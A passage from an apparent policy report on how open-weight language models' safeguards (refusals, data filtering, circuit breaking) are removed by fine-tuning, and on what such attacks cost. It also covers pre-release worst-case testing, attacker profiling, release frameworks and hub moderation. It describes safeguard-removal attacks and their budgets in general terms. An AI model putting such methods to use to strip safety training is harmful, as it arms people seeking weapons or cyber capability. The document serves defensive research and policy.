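In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered the training data, since tampering can't uncover knowledge that a model never learned. They drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology and flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. This flagged about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The strictest version of the filter removed all of them. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

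They then attacked the finished models by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 documents twice over, which accounts for the 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. An attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The filtered models still contained much less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered model.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous subjects. Circuit breaking quickly failed even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, while the filtered models learned nothing hazardous from those articles. Filtering therefore has a practical advantage, because many companies fine-tune models for harmless purposes and might otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

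Filtering has a weakness that a step count doesn't measure. A filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied to it, for example in a scientific paper included in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defenses in the study withstood fine-tuning together with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could also read it without the model, though this is less reassuring if the person can't understand it alone.

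The 10,000-step figure also comes from the people who built the models. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute it in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. After their short attack, a filtered model scored nearly as well as the unfiltered one on the questions used to train the attack, though it still trailed on new questions, with 54% against 60%. The two studies used different attacks, so the earlier measurements may still be correct, but 10,000 steps is too optimistic as a general estimate of what filtering can withstand.

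Even if the figure were right, it would not be a large obstacle, because thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Casper and colleagues. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make harmful tampering onerous enough.

### Scoring by the strongest attack

In their main results, Tamirisa and colleagues averaged TAR's performance over all 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues objected that 20 of these were variations on a single attack with the same data. Another kind of attack largely broke the safeguard, as the original paper also reported, but it accounted for only two of the 28 and so barely affected the average.

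Suppose that 26 attacks fail and leave the model at 25%, the score expected from guessing, while two succeed and raise it to 70% (round figures for illustration). The average is 28%, which makes the safeguard look almost perfect. Adding another 28 failed attacks would lower the average to 26.6% without making anyone safer. An attacker who intends to publish the model would try different attacks until one worked and then upload the 70% version, so the developer should judge the safeguard by the 70% score.

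An unreliable attack can still defeat a safeguard, because the attacker can retry until it works. If an attack costs $2.50 per attempt and fails 90% of the time, the attacker needs ten attempts on average, for a total of $25. Later users can then use the result without repeating the failed attempts. In general, if attempts are independent, an attack with cost *c* per attempt and chance of success *p* has an expected cost of *c*/*p*.

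Average harmfulness is an appropriate measure when the damage is accidental. A bank that unintentionally weakens a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for customer service affects only its own copy, so the developer wants to know what usually happens. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, a defense called CRL lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Against the strongest malicious attack it made almost no difference, with a score of 0.87 compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. A developer might reasonably use CRL to limit accidental damage, but shouldn't advertise it as protection against malicious attacks.

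*TamperBench*, by Hossain and colleagues, compares 21 models under nine attacks and reports both average scores and scores under the strongest attack. The strongest attack brought every model above 0.74. Averaged over malicious attacks, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B scored 0.76, and a version not trained to follow instructions scored 0.84. Under the strongest attack, they scored 0.85 and 0.89, so the difference was half as large.

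For most of these models the two scores are close, because nearly every malicious attack on a model's refusals works. The choice of score will matter more for a safeguard that stops most attacks but not all. Larger models were no more resistant. The same attack brought one 70-billion-parameter model to 0.93 and an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family to 0.83.

*TamperBench* also shows how much a defense's success depends on the strength of the attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defense called Booster against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. On Qwen3-8B, Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, every model they defended this way had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. The tests cover only refusals, so they can't measure how well filtering works.

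### Longer attacks

An attacker can decide how long to train after the developer has committed to a defense and released the model. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the attacker keeps training. They built six defenses into each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and attacked every combination at three training speeds, each for 3,375 steps.

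In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. On Llama 3.1, at the highest speed, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first third of the attack, over about the same stretch as in the undefended model, which means many of these defenses didn't delay the attacker much.

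One defense kept Zephyr's harmfulness score below 0.07 throughout, but it had already reduced the model's score on general tests from 66% to 43%. On Qwen3-8B, the same defense let harmfulness rise, but the attack also cut the general score from 46% to 26%. That would leave the attacker with a poor model. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, and they don't know whether the defense on Zephyr would survive a longer one.

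A useful durability report would therefore identify the cheapest attack that succeeded without ruining the model or, if none did, the most that the testers spent. A developer can compare "It withstood everything we tried up to $50,000" with an attacker's budget, but can't do the same with "It withstood 94% of attacks."

Qi and colleagues compare such limited claims with the ratings of safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. That rating is useful because a burglar who opens one safe still has to spend 15 minutes on the next. Every copy of an open-weight model is identical, so breaking the safeguard on one copy is like opening every safe at once.

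### How much is enough

A safeguard that costs too much to break today may be affordable to break next year. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing, and better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold. Together, these trends would make the cost fall about 4.2-fold a year.

Let *g* be that yearly factor, *B* the budget of the attacker whom the safeguard must keep out, and *t* the number of years it must hold. The safeguard then needs a circumvention cost today of at least

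*B* × *g*<sup>*t*</sup>.

Over three years, costs fall 74-fold at the faster rate and 2.7-fold if only hardware improves. The table applies both rates to an attacker with $10,000, which a determined individual might spend, and to one with $1 million who publishes the result. The larger sum is more than any publisher in this account is known to have spent on removing refusals, but only about three times the estimated computing bill for the largest version of Hermes 4, which Nous Research released for free. The last column gives the time until each attacker could afford to train the equivalent of a $10 million model from scratch.

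| Yearly fall in cost | Attacker's budget | Circumvention cost needed today to hold for three years | Time until the attacker could retrain a $10 million model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2-fold | $10,000 | $740,000 | 4.8 years |
| 4.2-fold | $1 million | $74 million | 1.6 years |
| 1.4-fold | $10,000 | $27,000 | 20.5 years |
| 1.4-fold | $1 million | $2.7 million | 6.8 years |

The attack that the filtered models survived cost about $200 by the higher of the available estimates. To keep out the individual for three years at the faster rate, a safeguard would have to cost 3,700 times as much to break, and for the publisher the factor is 370,000. Even at the slower rate, the factors are about 137 and 13,700. These factors somewhat overstate the gap because the $200 attack failed, so a successful one would probably cost more.

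The right rate for *g* is uncertain. Cheaper hardware helps with any attack, but Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress is about training new models. Someone attacking an old model must work with its existing design and may benefit from only part of that progress, which would put *g* between 1.4 and 4.2. However, attackers also develop better methods of their own. According to Volkov, a fine-tuning job that took hundreds of chip-hours in 2022 could take less than one by 2024, a faster fall than either rate in the table. If algorithms improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, the $74 million would become about $590 million.

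The cost of data need not fall with the cost of computing. O'Brien and colleagues cite a figure of more than $200,000 for creating the WMDP questions and the documents that go with them, and suggest that good data for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars. If *D* is the cost of data and *C* the cost of computing today, the circumvention cost after *t* years is roughly

*C*/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> + *D*.

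If *D* is $30,000 (an invented figure in that range), an attacker with $10,000 couldn't afford the attack even if computing were free, while the publisher with $1 million could afford it immediately. If somebody publishes the dataset, *D* falls to almost nothing for everyone, including people who want to attack other models.

Larger models may be harder to break, since each step of fine-tuning costs more. If the number of steps stayed the same, a $200 attack on a model of 7 billion parameters would cost about $80,000 on one with 2.8 trillion, the size of Kimi K3. At the faster rate, an attacker with $10,000 could afford that after about a year and a half. But larger models tend to learn more from each example, so they might need fewer steps. No one seems to have published measurements of how the cost of restoring filtered knowledge grows with model size.

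### When retraining is the cheaper attack

No safeguard can protect a capability once an attacker can afford to train the whole model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes a growing family of methods that aim to make removing a safeguard nearly as much work as full retraining. Even if one of them succeeded completely, an attacker who could afford to retrain the model could build one without the safeguard instead of attacking the original.

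Tamirisa and colleagues excluded such attackers from their tests for this reason. The exclusion is sensible on the day of release but becomes less so as training gets cheaper. At the faster rate, a model that cost $10 million to train would cost $1 million after 1.6 years, so no safeguard on that model could keep out the $1 million publisher for three years. That would be possible only for a model that cost at least $74 million to train.

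If only hardware improves, the publisher would have to wait 6.8 years, and the target would become possible in principle. The safeguard would have to cost $2.7 million to break, which is well below the $10 million cost of retraining but far above the cost of breaking any safeguard researchers have tested.

OpenAI, for example, used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost $6.3 million at an assumed $3 per hour. That cost would fall to $1 million in about 1.3 years at the faster rate and 5.5 years at the slower one. The estimate leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, so a newcomer would probably need longer.

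The true ceiling could be higher or lower than the cost of retraining. Retraining takes a skilled team, and a team that wanted the filtered knowledge would also have to collect the missing text. But an attacker interested in one subject doesn't need a general-purpose model, so a smaller and cheaper one might do. Another developer may also release an equally capable model without the safeguard, which would leave the first developer's safeguard protecting very little, at no cost to the attacker.

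### Time to the first public break

A dollar threshold depends on estimates of other people's budgets, skills and willingness to publish. Measuring how long a released model's safeguard lasts avoids some of that guesswork. This second measure, the time to first public break, would be the number of days between the release of the weights and the first public upload of a modified model that passes a fixed test. The test should require that the model complies with harmful requests or has regained the missing knowledge, and that it has kept most of its general ability. Hossain and colleagues' limit of a one-tenth loss would be reasonable for general ability.

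The two measures are related. If money were the only obstacle and the best-funded publishing attacker had a budget of *B*, a safeguard with an initial circumvention cost of *F* would last

ln(*F*/*B*) / ln *g*

years, as long as *F* is greater than *B*. Doubling the circumvention cost would then buy about six months at the faster rate and two years at the slower one. If *F* is less than *B* to begin with, doubling it may buy nothing.

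In practice, breaking a safeguard also takes time for reasons other than money. The large Llama 3's safeguards lasted 20 days, although the computing for an attack cost less than $2.50, because somebody had to take an interest, find suitable settings and check the result. Gemma 4's lasted only 90 minutes, according to Heretic's creator. The difference suggests that better tools removed most of this delay, which a dollar estimate would miss because it would put both safeguards in the same category.

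The time to first public break counts only the attackers who publish, whose success everyone else can use. It also reflects the failed attempts, labor and sponsorship that laboratory tests leave out. Its main drawback is that developers learn the result only after release, when they can no longer withdraw the weights, so it is most useful for choosing the next model's safeguards.

A safeguard may also last two years only because nobody wanted the model, so researchers should compare models of similar size and popularity. They should also keep unbroken models in the statistics, as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive when a study ends. If ten models use a method and three have been broken after a month, the average survival time of those three would make the method look far worse than it is.

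Private breaks don't appear in the record, and someone could publish a version of a filtered model with the missing knowledge restored without anyone noticing. For filtered models, the absence of a known break would be weak evidence that the safeguard had held unless somebody regularly tested new versions for that knowledge.

### What delay is worth

Even if every safeguard eventually fails and the break then reaches everyone at once, a more durable safeguard is still valuable because it delays the break. A model is most dangerous while it is better than the alternatives, and that period is short. If that period lasts 18 months and a safeguard holds for the first six, people who depend on a published modified version can use it for only the remaining 12.

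The benefit can continue from one model to the next. If producers always need six months to break a new model, modified models will always be about six months behind the originals. Software companies could use the unmodified model during that time to find and fix security flaws in their software, before attackers have an equally capable model without refusals. Six months would help much less against biological threats, because defenses such as vaccines and screening take years to prepare. In either case, the delay does little good if nobody uses it to prepare.

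Present safeguards against refusal removal don't delay attackers for anything like six months. Nobody can prepare a defense in ninety minutes, and raising the attacker's costs from $2 to $20 will not change that. The argument for delay supports funding safeguards that could last for months, but gives little support for small improvements to those that fail within a day.

Another reply is that some attackers never publish, so a safeguard can be worthwhile even if some people can afford to break it. Qi and colleagues likewise accept that a defense could be valuable because it raises costs for many adversaries, even if it doesn't stop the strongest one. But the benefit lasts only until someone who does publish can afford the attack. A developer who relies on it is assuming that the few people with enough money to break the safeguard won't publish.

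The threshold may also be lower for filtered knowledge than for refusals, because fewer well-funded groups have a reason to publish a model with that knowledge restored. If the largest budget among people willing to publish such a model is $50,000 (an invented figure), then at the faster rate a safeguard that will hold for three years must cost $3.7 million to break today, instead of $74 million.

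Filtering also has the best chance of any safeguard of being durable enough, despite the doubts raised by Rosati and colleagues. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about $100 of computing and still left their filtered models with less knowledge than the unfiltered one, whereas removing the refusals from a model of similar size costs less than 50 cents. The attacker also needs good data on the missing subject, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had filtered out. Other researchers who build such datasets to test their own safeguards must also decide whether to publish them, since publication would remove what may be the most expensive part of the attack.

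## Testing a model before release as a well-funded attacker would

No safeguard that researchers have tested would keep out a well-funded attacker for long. A developer can therefore assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and judge the model by what it could do without them. To find out, the developer attacks its own model before release, with as much money and skill as a real attacker might have. If one attacker can distribute the altered model to everyone, later users will get that version.

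Ordinary safety tests measure how often the released model refuses, so they don't show what a well-funded attacker could make it do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, the released model scored zero on a test of long written answers about biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, the model beat the experts' score of about 20%.

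### How OpenAI attacked gpt-oss

OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect data on a dangerous subject and at least $1 million for computing. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train the existing one much further. The budget is about the same as the $1 million publisher's in the earlier calculations.

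OpenAI mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behavior that earns a reward. Rewarding the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to 0% without harming its general abilities. The company then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

OpenAI trained the biology version to use a web browser and trained it on public and in-house data. It trained the cybersecurity version on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, along with five simulated computer networks.

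It compared the results with o3, then one of its best closed models, and in biology also with the leading open-weight models.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 |
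| Written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Solving problems with unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more biology tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser.

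The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches too soon, which a few weeks of training on hacking tasks wouldn't necessarily fix.

OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. It concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but wouldn't substantially advance them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, though it also considers threat models and available safeguards when making such decisions.

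OpenAI probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over other open-weight models, because it didn't give them the same extra training. Its biology comparison with o3, however, may have understated the added risk. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get from the public version with clever prompts, but a real attacker might get less than that and could lose their account.

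### What a richer or more patient attacker could add

A successful attack proves that a model can be made at least that dangerous, but somebody else might make it more so. OpenAI lists several limits of its own attack. Its training data were fairly small and included no real software flaws unknown to the software's makers. It used simple tools, although other research had found that teams of AI agents can do better. It also didn't try training the model on the hazardous documents it had filtered out before the original training.

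Restoring those documents might not help much. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had no such reduction in biology data, did about as well as gpt-oss on biology tests once both had lost their refusals. That suggests the filtering removed little useful knowledge, but only trying to restore it would show whether an attacker would gain anything.

Patience could also make up for a lack of skill. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges if it could try each one 367 times. An attacker looking for flaws in a copy of some software can make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention. An attacker can also wait for better tools and use them on the old weights, and a test before release can't anticipate those tools.

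The test may have been too demanding in one respect, because OpenAI used its own training software and specialists, which few outsiders with $1 million could match. The result is probably a fair guide to what a very competent publisher could have done in 2025, but it isn't an upper limit on what a state could do, or on what anyone could do several years later.

### Describing the attacker in advance

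How much testing a model needs depends on which attacker the developer has in mind. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers should describe that attacker in writing before they test. Otherwise, two companies can appear to measure the same risk while assuming very different attackers, and nobody can tell whether a low score means the model is safe or the attack was weak.

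Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the dangerous subject, organization, equipment, money and time. Each has four or five levels. The levels for money run from less than $1,000 to more than $10 million, and those for time from less than a day to more than six months. OpenAI's study falls in the $1 million to $10 million level.

Past attacks help put that range in context. Zhang cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. But the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in today's money on its program to make the nerve agent sarin. Although that sum covered a whole weapons program, not just computing, it shows that a group without state backing can have far more than $10 million.

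When Zhang surveyed the safety policies of 12 developers in April 2026, few described an attacker in much detail. Magic, an AI coding company, was unusually specific about cyberattacks, referring to a malicious person with three months, $1 million for computing and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. Other companies used undefined terms such as "well-resourced", and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker for either weapons or cyberattacks. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely published nothing of the kind.

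A written profile of the attacker affects how a test is designed. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalized microbiology student who works alone for months with less than $1,000. Another is a group of five criminals who have up to $1 million but want results within a week. Both might count as "moderately capable", but the student already knows the subject and would benefit most from help with planning, while the criminals need information about their target. A test with 367 attempts per task might suit a patient attacker, but not one in a hurry.

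Zhang recommends matching the strength of the attack on the model to the attacker's technical skill, so a test for someone with basic skills might use only clever prompts. For an open-weight model, that test would underestimate what the student could do, because the student can download a version that a team with $1 million has altered. A developer therefore needs one profile for the person who alters the model and another for the person who uses it. The first should be the best-resourced attacker likely to publish an altered model, and the second can be much poorer.

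### Many small increases

OpenAI's conclusion depended partly on what other open-weight models could already do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus for this approach, which judges a release by its marginal risk, meaning how much it raises or lowers risk compared with existing alternatives. Withholding a model doesn't protect anyone if an equally capable one can already be downloaded.

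The problem is that each release becomes part of the comparison for the next. To use invented figures, suppose that models become dangerous at a score of 50 on some test, that the best open-weight model scores 30, and that developers consider a three-point increase too small to matter. After seven such releases the best model scores 51, yet each developer could truthfully claim to have added very little.

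Modified versions of all seven models would still be circulating, so nobody could undo the increase by withholding the eighth. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* acknowledges this danger and recommends that developers also consider absolute risk. In the example, a limit on the total increase since a fixed date would have stopped the sequence, as would a rule against releasing any model that scores 45 or more.

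### Earlier triggers for open weights

Concordia AI and Z.AI propose thresholds designed for open-weight models in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The developer of a closed model can judge the system as customers will use it, with its refusals and monitoring in place. Concordia AI and Z.AI argue that the developer of an open-weight model should instead judge what a well-resourced attacker could extract from the weights, and that testing must include fine-tuning attacks.

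They also want open-weight models to trigger concern at a lower level of capability than closed models, whose developers can still watch for misuse. The difference may grow with model size, because research they cite found that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models.

Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society can withstand the harm. The same model could therefore be too dangerous this year and acceptable later, once software companies have fixed more flaws or DNA suppliers screen their orders better. The framework gives no formula for combining these factors and leaves the result to judgment.

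That judgment places a model in one of three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model's weights in full, but only if the risk remains broadly acceptable even for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions. A yellow-zone model should get a restricted or gradual release, for example to approved researchers. A red-zone model stays unreleased until it passes a new evaluation.

This is stricter than judging the model as released, and the green-zone rule accounts for sharing. But Concordia AI and Z.AI also tie the amount of testing to how a model compares with the best closed models. Models that exceed those need the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while models well below them need only simplified evaluation. If closed models improve quickly, an open-weight model could be well below them and still be dangerous. The framework also recommends periodic reviews of cumulative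 risk, but these would help only if they led to tests of models that had qualified for simplified evaluation.

### What developers do and what governments ask

Few developers have reported tests like OpenAI's. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5. They found tampering tests documented only for gpt-oss, but point out that the other developers may have run tests without mentioning them.

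gpt-oss is no longer the only example. Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, on July 15, 2026, as Ghaffary (2026) reported. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests before testing them on weapons and hacking tasks. It found that they remained comparable to existing open-weight models and offered no new help.

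That test was apparently narrower than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training the models to comply, but not training them to become better at biology or hacking. The test therefore covers removing refusals and gives little evidence about whether an attacker could restore capabilities. The company published its conclusions without scores or an attacker's budget, so outsiders can't compare the two studies. It also made a marginal-risk argument, that people could already download models at least as capable in these areas.

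In August 2026, Z.AI took a different precaution with GLM-5.3 by first having selected security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave more people access through its servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Concordia AI and Z.AI present this as an example of gradual release, but their account doesn't mention any attempt to fine-tune the model for harm.

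Under a July 2026 proposal from the counterterrorism field, every developer of a frontier open-weight model should try to remove its safeguards before release and publish the results. If the safeguards come off and the model is highly capable, the proposal is that the developer should consider a controlled release or none. Trying to remove the safeguards would be cheap but would rarely produce a surprise, since Hossain and colleagues broke the refusals of all 21 models they tested. Testing what the model can do afterwards is much more informative and much more expensive.

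Official requirements are less specific. According to Concordia AI and Z.AI, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks providers of open models that pose systemic risk to evaluate the models, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. "Adversarial testing" can mean fine-tuning a model for harm, but it can also mean typing in hostile prompts, which would miss most of the danger from an open-weight model.

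The Code also treats people who modify a model as its provider if they significantly change its capabilities or systemic risk. A company that restores hazardous knowledge to a model could therefore be responsible for testing the result. The rule is less likely to have much effect on an anonymous uploader.

In the United States, California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risks. Zhang finds that governments have so far mostly demanded transparency about weapons and cyber risks, without prescribing technical measures. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues), a research agenda written by scientists, is more explicit. It lists pre-release testing for deliberate retraining among its priorities for open-weight models, but it doesn't bind developers.

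### Could worst-case tests block good releases?

A worst-case test measures how much a model could help attackers, but not how much it could help everyone else. Open weights let hospitals keep patient data on their own computers, researchers study how models work, and security teams adapt a model to their own systems. The model's hacking skills could also help defenders find flaws before attackers do. A developer who considers only the worst case might withhold a model that would do far more good than harm.

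Many companies share this concern. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter, compares open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that Microsoft organized the letter and 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. He also quotes its argument that closed models aren't inherently safe, since they too can be breached or misused. Several signers sell the chips or cloud services used to run open models, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

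Testing is also expensive. An attack costing $1 million would add about 16% to the estimated $6.3 million computing bill for training gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI can afford that more easily than a university can. A rule requiring such a test for every small model would mostly stop people who pose little risk, which is a good reason to test only models capable enough to be dangerous.

The main reply is that a worst-case test only gives the developer information, which it can still weigh against the benefits of release. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both released their models after testing them. These two cases can't show how often such tests prevent a release, though, because a company that shelves a model has little reason to announce it.

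If a model does badly in testing, the company can still offer limited access to it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of access instead of a choice between open and closed. Thinking Machines suggests starting with monitored access for a small group, then letting customers fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Until then, the company could detect misuse and revoke access. Thinking Machines sells such a fine-tuning service, so it has a commercial interest in this arrangement.

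Gradual release delays access for people who need to run the model privately and for researchers who need the weights. Suppose, using invented figures, that a six-month delay costs the public $60 million in lost benefits, and that there is a 5% chance of discovering during those months that the model would do $2 billion more harm than good. Waiting then avoids an expected loss of $100 million, so it is worthwhile. If the chance is only 1%, waiting avoids an expected loss of $20 million, and the developer should release the model at once.

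Being too cautious is also an easier mistake to correct than being too bold, because a developer can release the weights later but can't take them back once they are public.

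## What hubs can achieve by removing modified models

Testing and gradual release can only help before a developer fully publishes a model's weights. After that, other companies decide how easily people can get an altered copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes the sites that distribute models and the companies that deploy them as the main remaining points of control. To remove a modified model, a hub needs a rule against it and a way to find it. The removal also has to last long enough to matter, which depends largely on how hard the original attack was.

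### Rules against modified models

NPR reported that people can download models that don't refuse requests, and the tools for making them, from public sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub. It noted this when reporting a remark by Andy Ogles, who attended a demonstration of such models with other members of the US House of Representatives in April 2026. Ogles said afterwards that the software was readily available on "kind of the black market".

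Hugging Face bans sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without consent and the publication of private information, according to *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. Before publishing a model, uploaders must also take "appropriate steps" to minimize the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' copy of the full policy, *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Hugging Face can delete or block content that breaks the rules and suspend the uploader's account.

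None of these rules prohibits removing a model's refusals in itself. Read literally, the duty on uploaders could still cover many modified language models, since a model that refuses nothing will presumably write terrorist propaganda too. Hugging Face doesn't seem to apply it that way, since the site hosted more than 6,500 models openly tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic in July 2026. The company has reserved the right to moderate other kinds of content as machine learning develops, as ConductAtlas notes, so it could be stricter.

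The duty on uploaders is due in large part to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Hugging Face changed its terms for all account holders after eSafety raised concerns about compliance (eSafety, 2025). It must now enforce those terms when it learns of a breach, and could face penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it doesn't. Under Australian rules, "model distribution platforms" may have to give users a way to report problems and run systems that deter people from using the service to store or distribute child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material (eSafety, 2026).

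Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 because of pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Heretic's code is on GitHub, and the site's community guidelines allow GitHub to delete or block content, make it less visible or suspend an account. Ollama's registry offers Dolphin models to anyone, so in practice it accepts at least some models that don't refuse requests.

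A developer can attach its own conditions to a model, such as license terms that prohibit certain uses. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that these conditions don't reliably carry over when somebody uploads an altered version.

### Laws that apply to the model itself

Before the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it was a crime in the UK to make, possess or distribute AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, but not to possess a model optimized for producing them. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, offenders train ordinary models on abuse imagery, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the modified models to other offenders at a significant profit.

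The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offense, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an image generator for producing abuse material. The definition covers programs, services and "information in electronic form", which is broad enough to include a full set of weights or a small adapter. According to the factsheet, the offense won't criminalize AI developers, because it targets people who optimize a model specifically to produce abuse material. *Online Safety*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, notes that the Act also covers tools for making fake intimate images.

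A hub that stores such a model for a user doesn't commit the British child-abuse offense if it didn't know what the file was when the user uploaded it and removes it promptly once it knows. This encourages quick removal but gives the hub little reason to search, because it is less likely to learn what a file is if it never checks. Australia's rules go further and call for systems that deter misuse. The British offense did not take effect at the Act's royal assent, and the official text still marked it as prospective in August 2026.

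European regulators may also become involved. The European Commission was examining a report that Hugging Face gives access to tools for making abusive images, according to Brandstätter (2026), in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*. The Commission pointed to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and to parts of the AI Act that were due to take effect on August 2.

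These laws and inquiries are mostly about images. A law can ban models adapted to depict child abuse by naming that purpose, which nobody defends. Language models without refusals are harder to ban this way because they usually have no single purpose, and a ban broad enough to cover them would also cover models that people want for fiction or security research.

### Finding the models

The easiest way to find modified models is by name. Producers label them openly because the labels attract users. But if Hugging Face had deleted every repository 10a Labs found with its searches, about 5,400 of the 17,727 deletions would have been mistakes. A ban would also give producers a reason to choose innocuous names, so the searches that work now would soon find much less.

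A hub can recognize exact copies of a file it has already deleted by comparing hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents. This takes little computation and makes very few mistakes, but any change to the file produces a different hash, so the check would miss a compressed copy. Hashes also help people find deleted models. 404 Media found that users could search by name or hash for re-uploaded copies of models Civitai had banned.

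Testing what a model does avoids the problem of misleading names. A letter to Hugging Face from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cites a test by AI Forensics, a technology watchdog, which gave a picture of a clothed woman to nine highly ranked image-editing tools on the site. Seven produced an image of her undressed. Hugging Face could easily have run the same test, since these tools work in a web browser.

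Models that users download are harder to test, because the hub has to load each one onto a suitable machine. If we assume that a test takes ten minutes and that 5,000 new models arrive each day, then at $3 an hour for a chip, the hub would spend $2,500 a day, or about $900,000 a year. Testing the three million models it already has would cost another $1.5 million. Very large models would cost much more to test, and people would still have to review disputed results. Casper and colleagues list testing on this scale as an unsolved problem, partly because models have so many different designs.

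A bad result on a safety test doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. The original Gemma that Abliterlitics tested complied with 123 of 400 harmful requests, and Mistral AI released its first model without moderation. To detect tampering, a hub has to compare the upload with its base model. A producer who knows the safety test could also train a model to pass it.

Restored knowledge might be easier to recognize. If a developer filtered virology out of a model, and an altered version answers far more virology questions correctly than the original, somebody has probably added that knowledge back. A hub couldn't tell from the test whether that person was planning an attack or running a medical laboratory.

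To make these comparisons, a hub needs to know which model an upload came from. Most uploaders declare it, and 10a Labs identified the base model for all but 6.3% of its entries. When uploaders don't declare it, the hub can often identify the base model from the weights, because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Comparing one pair takes little compute, but mapping how all the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons with current methods.

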